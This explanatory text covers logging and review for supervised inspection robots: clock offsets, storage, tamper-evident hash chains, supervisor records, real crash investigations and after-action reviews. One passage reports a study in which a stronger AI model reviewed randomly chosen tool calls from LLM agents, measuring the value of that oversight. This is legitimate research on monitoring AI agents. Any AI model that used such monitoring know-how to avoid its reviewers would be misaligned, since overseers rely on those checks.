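The control station logs the supervisor's button press and the robot logs its own response, but their clocks seldom agree. Suppose the station's clock is 1.5 seconds behind the robot's, so the press seems to come 1.5 seconds earlier than it did. Engineers might then blame the radio link for a delay that never happened. They might also conclude that the supervisor reacted when the robot was 2.8 m from the cable, when the real distance was about 2.05 m.

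The robot and the station can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The robot notes when it sends a message (t₁), the station notes when it receives it (t₂) and when it replies (t₃), and the robot notes when the reply arrives (t₄). If the message takes as long in each direction, the station's clock differs from the robot's by:

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Suppose the robot sends a message at 10:40:00.000 by its own clock and gets the reply at 10:40:00.110. The station's clock shows 10:39:58.540 when the message arrives and 10:39:58.550 when the station replies. The formula gives an offset of −1.51 seconds. The messages spent a total of 0.10 seconds in transit, so the estimate can be wrong by at most half that, 0.05 seconds, however the delay was split between the two messages.

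Clocks also drift. A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second will be 0.07 seconds out after an hour, so the exchange should take place at the start and end of a mission, and preferably in between. An underwater robot with no link to its station can do it only before launch and after retrieval, so engineers have to assume the clock drifted steadily between the two. The log should keep the original times and store the correction separately, so that engineers can redo it if they find a mistake.

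Even a single robot's record has to distinguish several times. The ethical black box stores its own time and the robot's time in each record, in case the two clocks disagree. MCAP stores both the time when a component published a message and the time when the recorder logged it. If the gap grows during a mission, the recorder is falling behind. The time when the scanner took its measurement may differ from both, so it should go inside the message. MCAP times can count from a calendar date or from when the robot started up, so the file has to state which.

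The entry below records the cable event after this correction, in the version where the scanner detected the cable. The crew later measured the cable at 17.20 m along the route.

| Robot time | Time in the station's log | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:10.00 | | Robot | Position 14.20 m; command and measured speed both 0.50 m/s; path clear |
| 10:42:11.00 | | Robot | Position 14.70 m; filter discards 6 laser points, 2.5 m ahead, as noise |
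| 10:42:11.91 | 10:42:10.40 | Station | Supervisor presses the takeover button for robot 1 |
| 10:42:12.00 | | Robot | Position 15.20 m; takeover received; control changes to manual; trigger fires |
| 10:42:12.11 | 10:42:10.60 | Station | Screen shows robot 1 under manual control |
| 10:42:12.20 | | Robot | Command: steer left at 0.20 m/s; measured speed 0.50 m/s |
| 10:42:12.60 | | Robot | Turning left; measured speed 0.20 m/s |

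At 10:42:11.00, when the robot was already within 3 m of the cable, the software discarded six points from exactly where the cable was. The takeover reached the robot about 0.09 ± 0.05 seconds after the press. The robot then took 0.4 seconds to slow down after the command, a delay that can be measured only if the log records both commands and motion.

### How much storage it takes

Images take up almost all the storage. At the ethical black box's suggested rates, an hour produces 1,800 sensor records, which total about 0.4 MB if each is as long as the draft standard's sample. An hour of camera frames, one every 10 seconds, takes 221 MB. Each frame is 307,200 bytes in the draft's example log, and the draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which doubles their size.

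The inspection robots need higher rates. The figures below are assumptions for one robot, except for the compression ratios, which are averages that the camera maker Stereolabs gives for its own recordings in *Record and Replay Camera Data with ROS 2*.

| Data | Assumed rate | Size for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Position, commands, motion and similar numbers | 100 values of 8 bytes, 10 times a second | 29 MB |
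| Laser scans | 1,000 points of 4 bytes, 20 times a second | 288 MB |
| Colour video, uncompressed | 640 × 480 pixels of 3 bytes, 10 frames a second | 33.2 GB |
| The same video, compressed without loss | 25% of the original | 8.3 GB |
| The same video, compressed with loss | 1% of the original | 0.33 GB |

The laser scans are small enough to keep in full, so reviewers don't have to rely on randomly chosen minutes to find a cable that the robot failed to detect. Video takes up much more space. Storing everything, including lossless video, for two robots and 2,000 one-hour missions would take about 34 TB.

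Lossy compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and the cable is thin enough to be lost. A cable 2 cm thick is only about 3 pixels wide at 2 m through a lens with a 90-degree field of view.

A reasonable plan is to keep lossy video of the whole mission, and lossless video only for the random sample and around triggers. With three random minutes per hour plus 30 seconds around each of four triggers, each robot records about 1.3 GB an hour, including the numbers and the scans. The 2,000 missions take about 5.4 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

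### Detecting changes to the record

The ethical black box protects each record with a checksum. If a reader recalculates it and gets a different result, the record has changed. The draft specifies a 64-bit code but leaves the method undecided, and it provides only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. MCAP uses an optional 32-bit code called a CRC. ROS lists settings that turn off most of these codes when writing MCAP files.

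Even a 32-bit checksum protects well against accidents, since random damage has only about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving it unchanged. But it doesn't protect against deliberate edits, because whoever changes the record can calculate a new checksum. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, and MCAP has no standard field for a signature.

A hash chain makes editing harder. A cryptographic hash is a code designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

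hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If someone deletes the row about the six discarded points, the next entry's hash no longer matches. To hide the deletion, that person would have to recalculate every later hash, which a computer can do in seconds. So the robot also has to send its latest hash to the control station every few seconds, and the station has to store it where nobody who can edit the robot's log can change it. Reviewers can also use those copies to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which they can't do from the chain alone.

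A digital signature adds evidence of where the log came from. The robot signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature is weak evidence if people who might want to change the log can also use the secret key, so the key should be kept in a chip that signs data without releasing the key. A signature also doesn't show that an entry is correct, because the robot will sign bad data from a badly calibrated scanner.

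Car standards have concentrated on access to the recorder. According to IEEE's summary, the 2021 edition of IEEE 1616 describes a lock for the vehicle's diagnostic port and a way to establish a chain of custody, a record of who has handled the data. NHTSA reports that the IEEE group that commented on the US rule warned that people could use an unlocked port to delete data after a crash. A lock helps prevent this, but engineers need hashes and signatures to detect tampering by someone who gets past the lock or changes the file after a legitimate download.

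### Tracing results back to the log

Engineers rarely put a raw log into a safety case. They use a result calculated from it, such as 4 late detections in 1,000 obstacles, which depends on the program that did the counting. A provenance link connects a result to its origins. For this count, it would contain the hashes of the mission logs, the version and settings of the counting program, the name of the person who ran it and the date. If someone later finds that the program treated obstacles hidden behind pumps as late detections, the engineers can find and redo every affected count.

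The record also needs to identify the robot's own software and settings. The robot can log a hash of both at the start of each mission, which will differ if either has changed. A version number alone could miss a change, because a technician can change the noise filter without changing the number.

### How long to keep the data

Winfield and colleagues report that an aircraft's flight recorder holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder. According to TRL, it isn't built to survive a crash, but it sends its data to the airline after landing for use in maintenance and safety work. Robots could likewise keep a small protected store on board for accidents and download the full record after each mission.

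After the download, how long to keep data should depend on its type, subject to any legal minimum. The counts of missions, obstacles and takeovers take up hardly any space, and engineers need them for as long as the safety case uses rates calculated from them. Laser scans are worth keeping while engineers might still want to run a better detector over them. Video takes up the most space and may show people at work, so it should usually be deleted first.

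A hash chain that includes the video itself breaks when the video is deleted, so the chain should include only the video's hash. For the same reason, a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries has to keep the hash of the last entry it overwrote, so that the remaining chain has a starting point. The crew should also log each deletion, because otherwise nobody can later tell a video that the crew deleted on schedule from one that somebody removed to hide a mistake.

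## What should be recorded about the human supervisor?

The robot's log records the takeover at 2.05 m from the cable, but engineers can't judge the sub-claim about takeover without knowing what led the supervisor to press the button. Engineers often neglect this kind of evidence. According to *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025), safety assurance tends to take a narrow, technology-driven view and concentrate on criteria such as overall performance.

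To reconstruct the supervision, reviewers need to know what the person could have seen and heard at each moment, and what the person did.

| Record | Pump-hall example | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | Camera pictures from both robots, side by side | Whether the cable was visible to the supervisor |
| Alerts and acknowledgements | None before the takeover | Whether the robot gave any warning |
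| Requests for help | Robot 2 asks whether it may pass a half-open door | What else needed attention |
| Who controlled steering and speed | The robot until 10:42:12.00, then the supervisor | Whose driving to judge |
| Inputs | Takeover button, then joystick to the left | What the supervisor tried to do, including inputs that had no effect |
| Communications | No radio calls | Whether a colleague warned or distracted the supervisor |
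| Number of robots watched | Two, both moving | How thinly the supervisor's attention was spread |
| The supervisor's account | Looked back from robot 2 and saw a line across the picture | What the supervisor noticed, and when |

The robot's own camera file can't replace a recording of the screen, because the screen may have shown a smaller, delayed or frozen picture.

A supervisor's response time depends on which event you measure it from. Suppose the cable became visible on the screen at 10:42:04.0, when the robot was 6 m away, and the supervisor pressed the button 7.9 seconds later, with 4.1 seconds to spare. Robot 2 had requested help at 10:42:03.0, and the supervisor answered that request at 10:42:10.4. Measured from that answer, the takeover took only 1.5 seconds. Training the supervisor to react faster would therefore save very little time here, while a rule that queues robot 2's requests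 might save several seconds.

The number of robots matters for the same reason. Imagine a supervisor who looks at each robot's picture for 10 seconds in turn. With two robots, each picture goes unwatched for 10 seconds at a time, so the supervisor will at least briefly see a cable that is visible for 12 seconds. With four robots, each picture goes unwatched for 30 seconds out of every 40, and the supervisor would miss the cable entirely in 45% of cases. Good response times with two robots are therefore weak evidence that the supervisor would respond as well during a shift with four.

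### Two road crashes

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combined the software's data with video from a camera that faced the operator.

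| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
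| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

Each time the software changed its classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it kept failing to predict that the woman would cross the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond in time.

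The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. Uber's video of all activity on the tablet showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from streaming services showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera alone could not have shown which device she was using, because the phone was outside its view.

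About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Anyone who measured only her responses to alerts would have thought she was supervising well. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so avoiding the crash depended on her noticing the pedestrian without an alert.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Investigators could have blamed the crash on bad classification alone if they had only the software's data, or on a distracted operator alone if they had only the phone records.

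The second crash led to a dispute over who had been in control. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using Tesla's automated driving technology (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within days, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

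Both statements agree with the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), which appeared about three weeks later. The driver had engaged Full Self Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to remain responsible, and had then overridden it by pressing the pedal to 100%. Fortune (2026) presented this as a sign that the software was not to blame. But the reading doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

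The log needs one field for whether the automation is engaged, and others for who is controlling the steering, the speed and the brakes. A single "on" or "off" field can't show that the automation is engaged but overridden.

### Gaze, workload and privacy

Gaze data can reveal poor supervision on trips where nothing goes wrong. The Tempe operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the lap before the crash, one of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road where the crash later happened. There was no takeover or collision at that moment, so only the gaze data could reveal the lapse. Gaze data is weaker evidence that a supervisor noticed a hazard, because people can look directly at something and fail to register it.

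Workload helps explain why a supervisor looked away or responded late. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) proposes measures of workload, trust, resilience and situational awareness for whole teams, but notes that they still need testing with real teams. Some of the measures use ordinary activity data, such as the share of time each person is occupied. The pump-hall crew could calculate that from help requests and button presses, without anyone wearing a sensor.

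A crew can score well while relying little on the automation. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers inside one vehicle operated armed robotic vehicles during gunnery exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, compared the scores with questionnaires, recordings of the crews' conversations and after-action reviews. Three of the four crews scored at least 600 points out of 700. But the soldiers had chosen to do many tasks by hand, and the robotic vehicles' operators rated the vehicles' autonomous ability at 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the vehicles would have performed by themselves.

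The gunners also had a low opinion of the autonomous driving, which they had not used. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators had influenced the gunners' opinion. This is a good reason to record each person's account separately, before the group discusses the mission, and to ask what the person saw and what they heard from others.

Recordings of conversation might show how well a crew is working. In four gunnery runs, words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6 to 8% of the crew's speech, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. Four runs are too few to set a threshold, so for now the pump-hall crew should record conversations mainly to find out who warned whom.

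These recordings reduce the supervisor's privacy. A camera that films someone's face for a whole shift will also capture private conversations and signs of illness, and a workload measure based on heart rate collects health data. The crew can limit this by having software turn the video into labels, such as "robot 1's picture", "robot 2's picture" and "elsewhere", and keeping the video itself only around triggers. Labels would have been enough to find the 26.5-second glance. But nobody can check the labels for mistakes once the crew deletes the video, so a small random sample of video is worth keeping too.

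Supervisors also need to know beforehand who can watch the recordings and for what purpose. In the 11 months up to February 2018, Uber's managers identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, gave nine of them remedial training and dismissed the other nine. They generally watched the video only after somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator, and send a report to a supervisor, when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. This is more intrusive than an occasional check, but it can interrupt a long glance before anyone gets hurt. (Fear of blame can also make people less willing to report problems, which is a separate difficulty.)

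### How a takeover hides a failure

Suppose the pump-hall robots would hit something in 20 of 1,000 missions without a supervisor. The supervisor prevents 19 of those collisions by taking over, and also takes over 81 times when the robot would have stopped on its own. The record contains 1 collision and 100 takeovers. Engineers would underestimate the robots' failures by a factor of 20 if they counted only collisions, or overestimate them by a factor of 5 if they counted every takeover.

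Developers of automated cars call a switch out of automated driving a disengagement. The number of disengagements per mile depends heavily on the operator, so it is not a reliable measure of how good the car is. A cautious operator produces more disengagements than a bold one in the same car. A company could also improve its figures by telling operators to wait longer before they take over, which would make testing more dangerous. The number can also be low because the operator is distracted. In Tempe, the car drove for the 19 minutes before the crash without a disengagement while the operator's phone streamed a television show.

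Definitions of "disengagement" also differ. Waymo has used the word for every exit from automated driving, whereas some Californian regulations count only certain safety-relevant exits, so comparing the two counts would be meaningless.

### Simulating what would have happened

One remedy is to take the supervisor out of the event afterwards, in simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo's test cars around Phoenix, Arizona:

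1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive a simulated car for a few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
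4. If the two still touched, they counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

The third step is necessary because other people would have reacted to the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If engineers replay that driver's movements behind a simulated car that keeps slowing, they get a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

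The data covered 6.1 million miles in 2019 with an operator in the driving seat and 65,000 miles without one up to September 2020. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so counting every disengagement as a prevented collision would have been wrong in nearly every case. The remaining disengagements led to 29 simulated contacts, which included five of the eight most severe contacts in the data. There were also 18 real contacts. Leaving out the simulated contacts would have lowered the rate from one contact per 130,000 miles to one per 340,000.

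Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Their model produced a single reaction to each situation, but real drivers' response times vary, and a small difference can determine whether two cars touch. They also used the software version running at the time of each disengagement. Later versions incorporated lessons from those events, so testing them on the same events would have overstated their performance.

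Waymo has since expanded its service with nobody in the driving seat, where no operator on board can take over and prevent a collision that the system would otherwise have had. In 2020, it had driven too few miles this way to give a useful estimate of the collision rate. A single collision in 65,000 miles is consistent with a true rate between about one per 12,000 miles and one per 2.6 million.

The cable is easier to simulate in one way, because it doesn't react to the robot. But the robot turned left after the takeover, so its later scans don't show what it would have sensed by driving straight on. To find out whether the software would have recognised the cable from 1 m away, engineers have to generate artificial scans, and the result depends on how well they model a thin cable. This method also needs a takeover to start from, so it won't find a hazard the supervisor never noticed.

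### Recording the reason

An easier remedy is to ask supervisors why they took over. After an operator disengaged the software in one of Uber's cars, the tablet showed two icons for 10 seconds. Operators were supposed to press "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it was not. "Autonomy" usually meant that the software had done something odd.

These codes separate alarming takeovers from routine ones, but they don't show whether the machine would have failed. A supervisor may honestly choose "Critical" for a robot that was about to stop. The pump-hall crew would do better with codes for what the supervisor actually knew:

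- The robot was not responding to a hazard that the supervisor could see.
- The robot had asked for help.
- The supervisor was unsure what the robot would do.
- The plan called for manual driving.
- The supervisor pressed the button by mistake.

The third code matters most for the count, because it gives supervisors an honest way to report a takeover that may have been needless.

Asking for a code immediately can distract the supervisor. The NTSB noted that Uber's lone operators occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. An inspection robot can stop while the supervisor answers, which a car in traffic can't safely do. Reviewers can add a second code after seeing the log and any simulation, but they should keep the first one. If they decide that half of the "not responding" takeovers were needless, the supervisors may need a better view of what the robot has detected.

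### Leaving some decisions unreviewed at random

Supervisors intervene when something worries them, so the cases where they intervene are harder than the rest. Comparing outcomes with and without intervention can therefore make a useful intervention look harmful. If the decisions a supervisor reviews are chosen at random, the reviewed and unreviewed groups are alike on average, and the unreviewed decisions show what the machine does by itself.

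In *Knowing When to Intervene* (November 2026), Sawarni, Xing and colleagues tried this with software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as a customer database. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the experimenters chose at random, with equal odds, whether to let it go ahead or have a stronger AI model review it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The experimenters then recorded whether the agent completed the whole task, because an early correction can change everything that follows.

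The basic calculation is short. For each decision, let A be 1 if it was reviewed and 0 if not, let p be the chance of a review, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimated benefit of review is the average over all decisions of:

A × Y / p − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − p)

With p at one half, this is roughly the success rate after a review minus the success rate without one. p doesn't have to be one half. If a crew reviews 90% of decisions, each unreviewed success counts ten times, which makes up for their rarity but makes the estimate noisier. Sawarni and colleagues add predictions of the outcome to reduce the noise.

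Their results suggest that reviewing some of an agent's actions helps much more than reviewing others. In simulated customer service, reviewing the tool calls that an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 used to look things up made almost no difference on average, but reviewing its requests for account details helped. In simulated phone tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 nano scored an estimated 1.8 points more when the reviewer checked a tool call involving times and calculations, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For tool calls that built a timestamp, the estimate was 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6.

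The second finding needs replication because the phone experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls, and two or three of the 49 95% confidence intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. The agents were also fairly small models tested on established benchmarks, and the reviewer was another AI model, so the study doesn't show how much a human supervisor would help.

In the pump hall, the crew could randomise decisions that do no harm if they go wrong, such as whether a person checks the robot's inspection photographs before it moves on. They should not randomise whether to save the robot from a real collision. Instead, they could hang a foam strip across a closed-off route, run the robot slowly, and tell the supervisor not to intervene on randomly chosen runs. These runs would show how often the robot stops by itself for foam strips, though the result may not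 apply to other obstacles.

### Checking assumptions about the supervisor

The sub-claim about takeover relies on assumptions, for example that a supervisor with two robots will notice an obstacle on the screen within 8 seconds. Engineers can look for such assumptions during design. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) starts from a diagram with a separate lane for the activities of each person or machine. Engineers mark every point where a human and the autonomous system interact, go through a general list of ways such an interaction can fail, and adapt the list to their application. Then they trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

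*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a process that engineers can repeat throughout a system's life. They use the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram to assess how well design features help people anticipate events and stay in control in various scenarios. They turn the results into claims about human interaction and document the context in which the underlying assumptions hold. For the 8-second assumption, that context might be two robots, the current screen layout and at most one request for help at a time.

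Post and colleagues provide for repeating the assessment on a schedule, to update the evidence in the safety case, and also when a signal suggests that an assumption may no longer hold. In the pump hall, a third robot, a new screen layout or a run of slower takeovers should each prompt a new assessment before the next scheduled one. The cable event should too, because 7.9 seconds is barely within the limit.

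Uber had such a signal about five months before the Tempe crash, when it went from two operators per car to one. It reasoned that the new tablet had made noting events simple enough for the driver to do alone. The inward-facing cameras were already recording video that could have tested this assumption about human interaction.

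## How is a mission reviewed, and does that improve the next one?

After the cable mission, the supervisor remembers steering around the cable, and the log contains positions, times and commands. In an after-action review, the crew compares the two. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, gives a common agenda that starts with ground rules, moves through the usual questions about the plan, the events and what to improve, and ends with a summary.

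The pump-hall crew can follow the same agenda with four people in the room: the supervisor, the technician who prepares the robots, the hall manager and a software engineer.

### The timeline and the plan

Most of the work in a review comes before the meeting. Morrison and Meliza report that leaders of army reviews spend considerable time on preparation, from designing forms before an exercise to combining data from several sources after it. For the cable mission, somebody has to correct the clocks, merge the logs of both robots and the control station, and choose a few events to discuss, such as takeovers, hard stops and requests for help. Other participants should be able to add events, because whoever prepares the timeline can pick only what the log contains.

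The timeline should list observations and leave out explanations. "Filter discards 6 laser points, 2.5 m ahead" belongs in it. "Software fails to recognise the cable" is a conclusion, and if the group reads it first, they may stop looking for other causes.

The group then goes over the copy of the plan saved before launch, because people who know how a mission turned out can easily misremember what they intended. This can also reveal gaps in the plan. Morrison and Meliza give a fictional example in which one tank platoon fails to provide covering fire and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. The plan had only implied that the first platoon should cover the second. In the pump hall, the plan might not specify which robot the supervisor should watch when both need attention.

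### Accounts first, then the log

Before anyone sees a replay, each person spends a few minutes alone writing down what they remember. Once the supervisor has watched the recording, nobody can tell which details they remembered from the mission and which they picked up from the replay. Useful questions include what the supervisor was looking at, when they first noticed the cable, and what they thought robot 1 was about to do.

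The group can then put the plan, the accounts and the log side by side:

| Matter | Plan | Account | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2's request about the door | Answer promptly | "It took me a couple of seconds." | 7.4 seconds from request to answer |
| Noticing the cable | Watch both robots | "I took over as soon as it appeared." | Visible on the screen for 7.9 seconds before the takeover |
| Robot 1's detection | Stop for obstacles | The technician: "The scanner can't pick up cables." | The scanner picked it up and the filter discarded the points |

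The supervisor was wrong about when the cable appeared on the screen but may have described the experience honestly. The takeover came 1.5 seconds after the supervisor had answered robot 2, so the cable may well have seemed to appear at that moment. The supervisor's account can also supply reasons that are missing from the log. For example, the request may have taken 7.4 seconds to answer because the camera angle made it hard to judge the gap beside the door.

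When an account and the log disagree, the group shouldn't assume the log is right. The picture on the supervisor's screen may have frozen, for example, so the group should check the screen recording.

### Causes, actions and owners

In the review Morrison and Meliza describe, the group agrees on the facts before it looks for causes, which keeps the discussion from turning into an argument. The leader asks open questions and collects several views of each event, but the participants reach their own conclusions.

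The cable event has at least three causes that the crew could act on. The filter discarded the points, robot 2's request held the supervisor's attention, and a contractor had hung a cable across the route without telling anyone. If the group stops at the first, it will fix the filter and leave the supervisor just as likely to miss the next hazard. (Agreement in a meeting doesn't prove that something was a cause, and testing that takes other methods.)

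Each action needs one named owner, a date and a way to tell whether it worked. If the group assigns the filter to "the software team", there is nobody in particular to ask about it at the next review.

| Finding | Action | Owner | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter discarded the cable | Change the filter and test it with thin objects | Software engineer | Detection distance for cables, and the number of false stops |
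| One request took 7.4 seconds to answer | Make the other robot pause while the supervisor answers | Technician | Distance that either robot drives during a request |
| Nobody knew about the cable | Have contractors report work in the hall, and walk the route before launch | Hall manager | Obstacles that robots meet after a completed walk |

The list should also include practices to keep. The supervisor looked back at robot 1 straight after answering robot 2, and that habit prevented a collision. The next review starts with the actions that are still open. The safety engineers decide separately whether any finding changes a claim in the assurance case.

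### When a teammate is a machine

In Morrison and Meliza's tank example, people learn during the discussion that the first platoon reached its position late, and someone can then ask its leader why. If that platoon had consisted of robotic vehicles, people could explain the delay only from the vehicles' logs or by guessing. The technician's remark about the scanner is that kind of guess, and the crew would have bought a new scanner if they had acted on it.

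Someone at the review has to present the robot's record, and that person should know which entries are measurements and which are the software's estimates. The group should also ask the people on the mission what they believed the robot was doing and compare their answers with the log. A supervisor who thought robot 1 had detected the cable and would stop has a different problem from one who hadn't noticed the cable.

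After the discussion, the supervisor can divide attention differently on the next mission, but the robot will discard the same points again until somebody changes its software, settings or route. Robot 2 will do the same if it runs the same filter.

Brewer and colleagues show that an ordinary review can still be useful. In the Fort Carson exercises, one crew scored only 299 out of 700 points and was slow to identify targets and to fire. The soldiers' comments in the reviews also helped explain why they distrusted their new systems, which the scores alone would not have revealed. They worried about safety and reliability, and a possible lack of transparency when something failed made these worries worse.

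### Do reviews improve performance?

Most of the evidence comes from teams and individuals without robots. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 participating units, some of them individuals and some teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if it met four conditions:

- The participants worked things out for themselves, at least in part, and didn't just receive feedback.
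- The purpose was to improve, not to judge.
- The discussion dealt with specific events.
- The information came from more than one source, such as several team members, an observer or a video.

Cohen's *d* measures the benefit of a debrief as the difference between average performance with and without one, divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.67 means an average performer with a debrief does better than about 75% of those without one.

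Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect of reviews as a 25% improvement, and others have repeated the figure. All their percentages correspond to changes in percentile rank, in this case from the 50th to the 75th, so a crew that completes 20 inspections a day should not expect to complete 25 after it starts holding reviews.

Practice could explain part of the benefit, because 29 of the 46 samples had no separate group that went without a debrief. The other 17 had one, and their average benefit was slightly higher, at 0.72. This is the best reason to think that debriefs help beyond practice alone, although many of the studies didn't assign people to groups at random. Only six samples came from real work instead of simulations, and their average benefit was 0.56.

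Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies. Muñoz (2022) reports their average effect as 0.79, which would put an average performer with a review at about the 79th percentile. ACU, the Australian Catholic University, rates the quality of this meta-analysis as on the lower side because it didn't analyse how much results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. So the larger figure is not a better estimate than the older one. Both figures show a benefit, and a moderate benefit for human teams seems well supported.

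The two meta-analyses are less helpful on how to run a review:

| Choice | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur, as summarised by QIC-WD |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams do better when they lead themselves, and individuals when an expert leads |
| Recordings | 0.66 with video or other media and 0.62 without | Objective records such as video make reviews more effective, though individuals led by an expert need them less |
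| Structure | 0.69 with high structure and 0.54 with moderate structure | Makes no difference |
| Length | No clear relationship with the benefit | Sessions over 20 minutes suit individuals better than teams |

The findings on recordings seem to conflict, but a "media aid" is not quite the same as an "objective record", which can be a document. The findings also come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 113 after-action reviews in 91 studies and found that technology is largely a side issue in this research. It usually supported the task under review, as a simulator does.

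The findings on individuals are probably the best fit for a single supervisor, in which case someone who knows the robots well would lead the review. Regardless of these averages, the crew has a reason to keep a log, because nobody in the room could have remembered the six discarded points.

### An experiment with supervised vehicles

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of reviews on a task much like the one in the pump hall. Sixty-six people at two universities in Michigan each supervised two simulated ground vehicles, which drove separate routes over rough terrain and sent back live video.

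The vehicles drove past ordinary obstacles by themselves. At a caution sign, a vehicle slowed down, and the supervisor could take over to drive faster. At a stop sign, it stopped and signaled for help. On each mission, one vehicle stopped just as the other slowed down. The vehicles also marked yellow cars with a flag, but unreliably, so the supervisor had to correct their mistakes. Between these events, the supervisor counted people, bags and other objects in still pictures.

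The experimenters measured situational awareness by pausing the simulation five times per mission. They asked three questions about each vehicle at each pause, covering what the supervisor had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next. The maximum score was 30 points.

After the first mission, each person reviewed four events from it in one of three formats, chosen at random:

- **Enhanced replay.** The recording showed the person's steering, braking and button presses. A coloured outline around each vehicle showed whether it was driving itself, slowing down, stopped or under human control, and colours on the road marked the level of hazard.
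- **Screen recording.** The person watched the same events without any additions.
- **Speech alone.** The experimenter described what the person had done.

In every format, the experimenter also explained what the person should have done. Everyone then supervised a second mission on a new map.

Average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4, a clear difference statistically. Awareness rose from 22 to 24 points, which was borderline. The formats did not differ significantly:

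| Average gain | Enhanced replay | Screen recording | Speech alone | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, everyone | 24% | 16% | 20% | 0.37 |
| Awareness, everyone | 19% | 9.7% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Awareness, people who began below average | 72% | 22% | 42% | 0.10 |

The *p*-value is the probability of differences at least this large if all three formats worked equally well.

Dallas and colleagues conclude that the enhanced replay helps people who start with low awareness, but the evidence is weak. Differences like those in the last row would appear by chance about one time in ten, and this was one of several comparisons. The row covers only 28 people, about nine per format. In a direct comparison, the gap between the enhanced replay and the screen recording was also marginal (*p* = 0.08). Speech alone did better than the screen recording, so the results aren't evidence that more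 pictures always help.

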